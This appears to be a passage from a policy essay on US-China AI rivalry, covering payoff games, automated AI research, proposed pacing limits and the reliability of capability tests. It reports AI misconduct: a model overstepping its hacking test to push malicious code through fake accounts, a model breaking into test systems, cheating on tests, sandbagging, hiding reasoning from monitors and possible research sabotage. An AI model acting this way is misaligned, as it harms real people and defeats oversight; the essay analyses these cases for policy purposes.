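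The earlier game shows what this belief would do. A state gets 10 for crossing a threshold alone, 7 if both refrain and 5 if both cross, and a disaster costs each state 100. At a risk of 6% from each state that crosses, both do best to refrain. Now suppose each government thinks its own system is safe and its rival's carries the 6% risk:

| Expected payoff to one state | Rival refrains | Rival crosses |
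|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 7 | −6 |
| **Cross** | 10 | −1 |

Each state now does better by crossing the threshold, whatever the other does. When both cross, each expects −1 instead of the 7 it would get if neither did. Assuming a greater danger from the rival's system does not change this incentive, because a state bears that risk whether or not it crosses too. The harm is still common to both, but the two governments have to deal with it as they would with opposing missiles. Each would give up its project only if the other did the same and it could check that the other had stopped.

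An agreement is even less likely if only one government believes that both countries' systems are dangerous. Suppose Washington thinks both countries' systems carry a 6% risk, while Beijing worries only about American ones. Washington refrains whatever Beijing does, and Beijing crosses the threshold because it expects a payoff of 10 from crossing and 7 from refraining. Beijing has no reason to sign an agreement, since it already has the American restraint it wanted.

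The evidence gives neither side much reason for such confidence. After July, American officials cannot plausibly claim that only Chinese AI exceeds its permissions. Chinese officials can reply that Kimi K3 merely used an open connection and that an American company ran the test. They would find it harder to dismiss the Fudan experiments, in which Chinese researchers tested models from both countries and Alibaba's model copied itself more often than Meta's. A government is more likely to believe a warning about its own country's AI if its own scientists produced the result. The most persuasive next step would therefore be for laboratories in both countries to run the same tests on their own strongest models.

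## Automating AI research

Laboratories already use their strongest models to help build the next ones. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do it faster. Such a system could alarm a rival country without escaping its data centre or attacking anyone, because it could leave that country far behind while doing exactly what its developer wanted.

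### How the loop works

One turn of the loop has five steps:

1. Researchers or AI agents propose a change that might improve training.
2. Agents write the code and test the change on a small model.
3. Agents or people interpret the results and choose the next experiment.
4. The developer puts the successful changes into a large training run.
5. The new model takes over more of this work and does it faster.

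Most improvements from AI research are small, but their effects can multiply. Fourteen improvements that each make training 5% more efficient are together worth about as much as doubling the computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that AI is well suited to this work, because years pass between major new ideas and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

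Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research twice as fast. If the problems stay equally hard, the next three generations take six months, three months and six weeks. If each generation is twice as hard to build as the last, every one still takes 12 months. If each is three times as hard, each takes longer than the last.

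### What could slow it down

Some of the time a research project takes does not depend on how fast researchers think. Suppose a new model needs eight months of research and then a two-month training run. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole project takes 2.8 months instead of ten, which is only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the research were instant, the project would still take two months because of the training run.

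Experiments also need chips, and more AI researchers would have to share the same ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the effect with a simple model. If more training compute and better algorithms each normally contribute half of progress, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, research output with the same chips grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

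Cotra's range for the start of the speed-up is four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of it comes from AI. The easiest discoveries then run out sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that doubling progress now takes researchers working about ten times as fast. Others disagree widely, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows:

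| Estimate | Speed-up in researchers' work needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| **Redwood Research** | About 5 times |
| **AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood** | About 8 times |
| **Cotra** | 4 to 9 times at first, about 10 times now |
| **Anthropic, as Redwood reads its estimate** | About 40 times |

According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. That would be more than enough on three of these estimates and far too little on Anthropic's.

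Anthropic expects human review to become another bottleneck if engineers cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. It thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends, though their advantage is shrinking. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, five months later, this rose to 64%. Because the test used only moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, it shows that the models improved but not that they have better judgement than people.

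### What the companies report

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times.

In a more open-ended test, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not work as well on full-sized commercial models.

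According to a securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026 and over 90% in September. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

A more relevant figure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share along with measures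 of how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that a laboratory can automate most of its coding without speeding up its AI progress much. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and investment.

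A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI can contribute heavily to progress without making it faster than before, and Kavukcuoglu may have meant newer work. His interview remark is also weaker evidence than a measured trend, though that measurement comes from Google DeepMind itself.

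### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too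 low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

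Faster growth in AI capabilities does not prove that AI caused the speedup. Capability scores across the industry had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI could do little research. Epoch AI links that change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers and actions. METR's case for AI as the cause therefore depends on its other evidence, most of which is not public.

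Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible reason. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, although METR could still state its main conclusions freely. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the findings.

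The estimate matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the usual pace of AI progress. Cotra explains that the usual pace means the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly have caused the doubling. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In a securities filing that Cotra quotes, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

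Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold.

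METR had been more critical of the February version of the risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The company has since given outsiders much better data, but the measurements are still so uncertain that an honest assessor could place Anthropic on either side of its threshold.

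### The largest lead and the largest shared risk

Faster research widens an existing lead. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rival when AI doubles the American developer's pace of research, while the rival's stays the same. A year later, the lead equals 18 months of the rival's work. The rival can narrow the gap by copying published methods, training on the leader's outputs or stealing its model, but it has strong reasons to fear falling permanently behind.

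Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR heard of early signs that this might change. Extrapolating from one fast year assumes that AI improves at least as fast as problems get harder.

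The same speed leaves people less time to find faults in each model before it helps build the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that a capable enough system could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the system's own goals. If people no longer understood the research, they might not notice. If such a system escaped control, both countries would bear the consequences, whichever had built it.

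In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compares future systems with the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet. The July agents were nowhere near able to do so, but they kept working together after finding an unexpected route to their goal.

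A larger shared danger does not always make restraint easier. Suppose that, in the earlier game, a state gains 50 instead of 10 by crossing alone, loses 50 instead of nothing if it is left behind, and loses 500 instead of 100 in a disaster. Each state still gets 7 if both refrain and 5 if both cross safely. Each now does better by crossing, whatever the other does, at any risk below 8.6%. The threshold was 3% in the original game, so the larger prize and the fear of domination outweigh the fivefold increase in the loss from disaster. At a risk of 5%, both states cross and each expects to lose 45.

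### Pretraining loss as a limit

Since governments and companies cannot rely on fear to produce restraint, some people in the industry have proposed measurable limits. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The letter showed that many people doing this work wanted the option to pace it, but it left open what to limit.

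In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues for comparing models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

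OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own software that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trends to the results for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know which ones. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. A model's loss would have taken about 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old pace, but it takes about seven weeks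 at the new pace, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

A loss threshold has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because loss also falls when better algorithms make training more efficient. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and researchers can still use it when models have reached the maximum score on ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss trend. Kaplan welcomes loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

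The most important problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that this loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's capability scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

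Companies could also raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one or struggle to distinguish it from a legitimate change in training.

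Kaplan's third concern is that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that further training might be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

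Comparing losses between companies is a smaller difficulty. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. Their average losses per token are then 1 and 0.65. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could provide a shared set of test passages.

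### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A limit on the finished model's capability would cover gains from reinforcement learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating both each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The index misses work that no benchmark measures well. The two models that topped it in November 2026 both failed Hong's test of real work. The index also does not measure whether people can understand or control a model. Its single score cannot distinguish a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at AI research from one with the opposite strengths.

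Its precision is also limited. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. According to Epoch, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval covers about six months of progress. A developer that stood to lose from a high score could also choose tests or settings that kept it low.

Public scores can leave out the models that matter most to self-improvement. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A laboratory can use such a model for research months before releasing it, so a limit that applied only at release would come too late.

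Kaplan proposes tracking pretraining loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and its contribution to AI research. This would close most of the gaps, but developers would have to agree on several measurements and decide what to do when the results conflict.

### Waiting periods and limits on research

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps: giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended.

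*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) rejects a general pause but proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The main idea, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

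The rule would only delay the use of a new model for AI research, so companies could still sell the model or use it in medicine. But they could also keep improving algorithms with their older models. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Both estimates are very uncertain and assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid improvement.

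Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic could spend those six weeks improving its algorithms, then recover most of the lost time when the run began.

Lifland and colleagues propose stronger limits. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave only 5% for private work on capabilities. Auditors could check the split without having to decide which private projects counted as safety research.

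Under a third option, companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues would ideally move eventually to a legal limit on total risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month, enforced by independent assessors. Even this limit could allow a risk of about 11% over a year if every month carried the full 1%.

Either limit could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. Companies under a loss limit can accumulate better algorithms without using them, while companies under a compute limit can redirect their chips once the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit because it would provide more time, but they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. Unused algorithms are a further problem for rival states because they are small enough to steal and would be most valuable to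 a country that had not accepted the limit.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a two-month delay would use up a third of it and a five-month delay would use up most of it.

Amodei accepts that democracies should not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, but thinks export controls can help democracies keep their lead even if they slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. This argument justifies a delay of a few months, but not one of several years.

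Lifland thinks safety requires several years. Since the American lead is much shorter, he argues for pausing AI research soon, using the pause to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and continued towards superintelligence, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei reaches a different conclusion from the same short lead because he seems more confident that careful work at home can make the danger very small.

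Lifland and colleagues also question whether China would keep advancing at its present speed if American companies paused, since Chinese developers would have less capable models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, because China could catch up by copying but not pull ahead that way. To go further, it would depend on its own researchers and its smaller supply of chips. But Chinese developers already produce strong original models, and by then their own AI might be speeding up their research, so the United States could still permanently lose its lead by waiting six months.

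An agreement would remove the need to gamble on this, but each government would have to inspect the other's laboratories. Anthropic invited in METR, an American nonprofit, and still withheld most of the key evidence from publication because it might help competitors. A Chinese inspector would ask for the same evidence while working for the competitor the US government fears most.

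## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

A Chinese inspector who read Anthropic's evidence would need to know whether the tests measured the ability that matters and whether Anthropic had handed over the real results. Beijing could not rely on a test run inside a closed American laboratory, even if the test was accurate. If both governments watched the test, both could still get the wrong answer because it measured the wrong ability.

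### Scores that are too low or too high

A test can understate a model's ability if the testers stop it too early. An agent uses tokens at every step, and testers cap the total to limit the cost. In 2026, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens per task, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the cap from one million tokens to ten million improved performance by about 25%. An intelligence service attacking a single target can afford far more computing for it than a tester can for each of hundreds of tasks, so a low score under a tight cap is weak evidence that a model hasn't crossed the threshold.

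Safeguards can also hide a model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects refusals instead of a lack of skill. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about viruses and answers 60 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 60%, but it might score about 86% if a thief stole the weights and trained away the refusals.

Test material in training data makes a model seem more capable than it is, because the model can repeat answers it has seen without having the skill. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists this overlap among the known problems with the reliability of AI tests. A model that can solve 40% of unfamiliar questions would score 52% if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the test.

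Models can also find answers during a test, as Kimi K3 did on GitHub. AISI looks for cheating in its own evaluations but treats its counts as a minimum, because its monitor may miss cases. A configuration error made one hacking test impossible, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. Cheating like this makes the score useless as a measure of the intended skill, but it is worrying evidence about how the model behaves.

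Even an honest score does not show how far a model is from being dangerous. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 on its capabilities index and now scores it at 150, only because it changed the scale. The distances between models also depend on Epoch's formula, in which a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark can count as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. METR's time horizons have a similar problem. If every extra hour represented the same amount of progress, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

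Scores are still good enough to rank models, but a treaty limit such as 170 on Epoch's index would be a guess until someone showed what models with that score can do in the real world. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfect, whereas an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it rarely succeeds. Attackers who can keep trying are closer to the second case, because they can tolerate many failures.

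A test also stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so AISI could not determine how much more the models could do. METR had the same problem when it ran out of long tasks.

Differences between test conditions and real ones can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A hacking range with no defenders makes a model look more dangerous than it would be against an alert security team, while an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested makes it look safer. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, the range built around industrial equipment. It had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show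 that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version finished the range a month later.

Realistic tests can themselves do harm. AISI used to give agents internet access in hacking tests because real attackers would have it. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found that the incident had caused no real harm, but it paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*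 (2026). The controls are sensible, but they probably make the tests less like a real attack.

### Models that hold back or suspect a test

Deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging, makes a model look safer than it is. In 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Newer models may behave differently. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed. Even if models sandbag only when told to, that offers rivals little reassurance, because a government that wanted its model to look weak could tell it to sandbag.

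A model may also behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected.

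A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently, so Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that this awareness shaped a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a test result for awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of their training or because they recognise the tests.

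Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, because a model that would leave real people alone might attack simulated ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such attacks as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which is prudent because the people it targeted in July were real.

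Evaluation awareness matters most for loss-of-control thresholds, which depend partly on how a model tends to behave. It affects a test of biological knowledge only if the model also fails on purpose.

| Source of error | How it usually makes a model look |
|---|---|
| **Weak elicitation** | Safer |
| **Test material in training data** | More dangerous on tests of skill, possibly safer on tests of good behaviour |
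| **No natural unit** | Either, depending on where somebody draws the line |
| **Tests that are too easy for the model** | Safer, because the score cannot rise any further |
| **Unrealistic conditions** | More dangerous if defenders are missing, safer if an irrelevant obstacle blocks the model |
| **Deliberate underperformance** | Safer |
| **Evaluation awareness** | Usually safer, but more dangerous if the model thinks its victims are simulated |

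### When half the alarms are false

A fairly accurate test can still raise many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and one model in ten is dangerous. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Safe** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
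| **Total** | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flagged models are safe. The test catches nearly all the dangerous models, but there are nine times as many safe ones, so a 10% error rate among them produces just as many flags. A clean result is more informative, since only 10 of the 820 unflagged models, or 1.2%, are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models tested. That risk might be acceptable for a model that could help with fraud, but not for one that could help start a pandemic.

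A second test with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. It would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models that the first test flagged and nine of the 90 safe ones, so 90% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But requiring two flags would let 19 dangerous models through instead of 10. The mistakes also may not be independent, since a model that sandbags on one test may well sandbag on the other.

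Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same flag. Suppose Washington thinks half of advanced Chinese models are dangerous, while Beijing thinks one in 100 is. After the test flags a Chinese model, Washington should put the chance that it is dangerous at 90%, but Beijing should put it at only about 8%. To bring Beijing to 90%, the test would have to flag only about one safe model in 1,000. Evaluators would struggle to prove that a test was so accurate, because they have no large set of models already known to be safe or dangerous.

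### Why a rival may not believe the result

Governments also have reasons to hide or exaggerate what their models can do. A state with a breakthrough may keep it quiet so that a rival does not copy it, speed up its own work or, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, sabotage the project. If an agreement restricts models above a threshold, every developer gains by scoring just below it. A state that is behind may exaggerate its capabilities to deter an attack.

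An honest government might still refuse to let a rival check its results for fear of espionage. Testing whether a model could attack a country's power stations may require detailed knowledge of how they are protected. Bucknall and colleagues explain that methods for eliciting a model's abilities are sensitive too, because a rival can use them to improve its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. A state that wants a dangerous skill can also use a precise test of that skill to measure its progress.

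Either government may also suspect the other of offering a weaker model for testing and hiding its strongest one. If the two countries built their verification tools together, one might insert a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to people who find flaws in them.

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in the Fortune article *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an AI pact should not depend on trust. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable and the penalty large enough that a state gains nothing by it. In the earlier game, a state gains 3 by crossing the threshold while its rival refrains, if the risk of disaster is negligible. A 30% chance of detection would remove that gain if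 the penalty for exposure were at least 10. It is harder to find a penalty that one great power could reliably impose on another.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government already tests Chinese models without an agreement, because their developers publish the weights. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper estimated the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

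Both put the model behind, and DeepSeek had no commercial reason to admit this unless it was true. But under an agreement with a capability threshold, DeepSeek could avoid restrictions by emphasising how far behind it was, while American officials might want to show that DeepSeek's model had crossed the threshold.

CAISI's reports also mix safety with commercial rivalry. An earlier report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, and that CAISI found DeepSeek's models worse on cost, security and adoption. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered Chinese-language censorship and noted that the model had only 10% as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1. Such facts are useful to customers, but they make it easy for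 a Chinese official to dismiss a whole report as advertising for American companies.

CAISI's test of Kimi K3's hacking ability is a better template for a shared process. It shows how many ExploitBench tasks the model and its competitors completed at each stage of developing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. Chinese laboratories can download the same weights and check these results stage by stage.

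Chinese testers cannot examine the weights of the strongest American models, because the companies keep them private, and some of those models are never released to the public. Beijing would therefore have to trust American test results, while Washington could test Chinese models itself. Even so, tests of Chinese models cover only those that Chinese companies choose to publish.

### Joint tests and the easier job of verification

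In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested frontier models, including OpenAI's o1, before their release. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run a pilot exercise with test software from two of its members. In 2026, AISI announced agreements with Germany and Australia. The Australian agreement covers good practice in evaluation and sharing research findings. These governments are friendly, so their work shows that joint testing is technically possible but not that rivals would accept it.

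Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint evaluations or shared infrastructure between rivals, but they think these would be harder than research on verification and shared protocols. In a joint test, each side may need privileged access to the other's models and test systems, and could tamper with them. Verification can be narrower than evaluation because it checks a claim the developer has already made, such as how much computing went into training a model, rather than trying to discover what the model can do. Governments can therefore decide beforehand which facts they are willing to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries allowed foreign observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

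Cold War nuclear testing is a close precedent for checking whether a threshold has been crossed. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic readings, and American officials suspected Soviet violations. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990 with stronger verification provisions. AI evaluators have a harder task because AI capability, unlike an explosion, has no natural unit, and a model can deliberately underperform on a test.

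Computing power has a natural unit too, which is one reason Scher and colleagues base their proposed treaty on chips. They would find chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. They would also ban unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitoring chips could make a capability test more believable by reducing the chance that a government had trained a stronger model and hidden it from the testers, though it would not show what a model can do.

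### The same tests with private results

Two rivals could agree on a test, run it separately on their own models and tell each other only whether a model had crossed the threshold. Neither would have to reveal its scores, its weights or its best elicitation methods. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols carry little risk when they record what both sides already know, although governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. They also think general testing software, such as AISI's Inspect, is unlikely to reveal secrets.

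Either government could lie about its result, so a shared test method would not show Beijing that Washington was being careful. It would still let each government learn about its own models from a test that the other's scientists accepted, which could persuade it to be careful at home.

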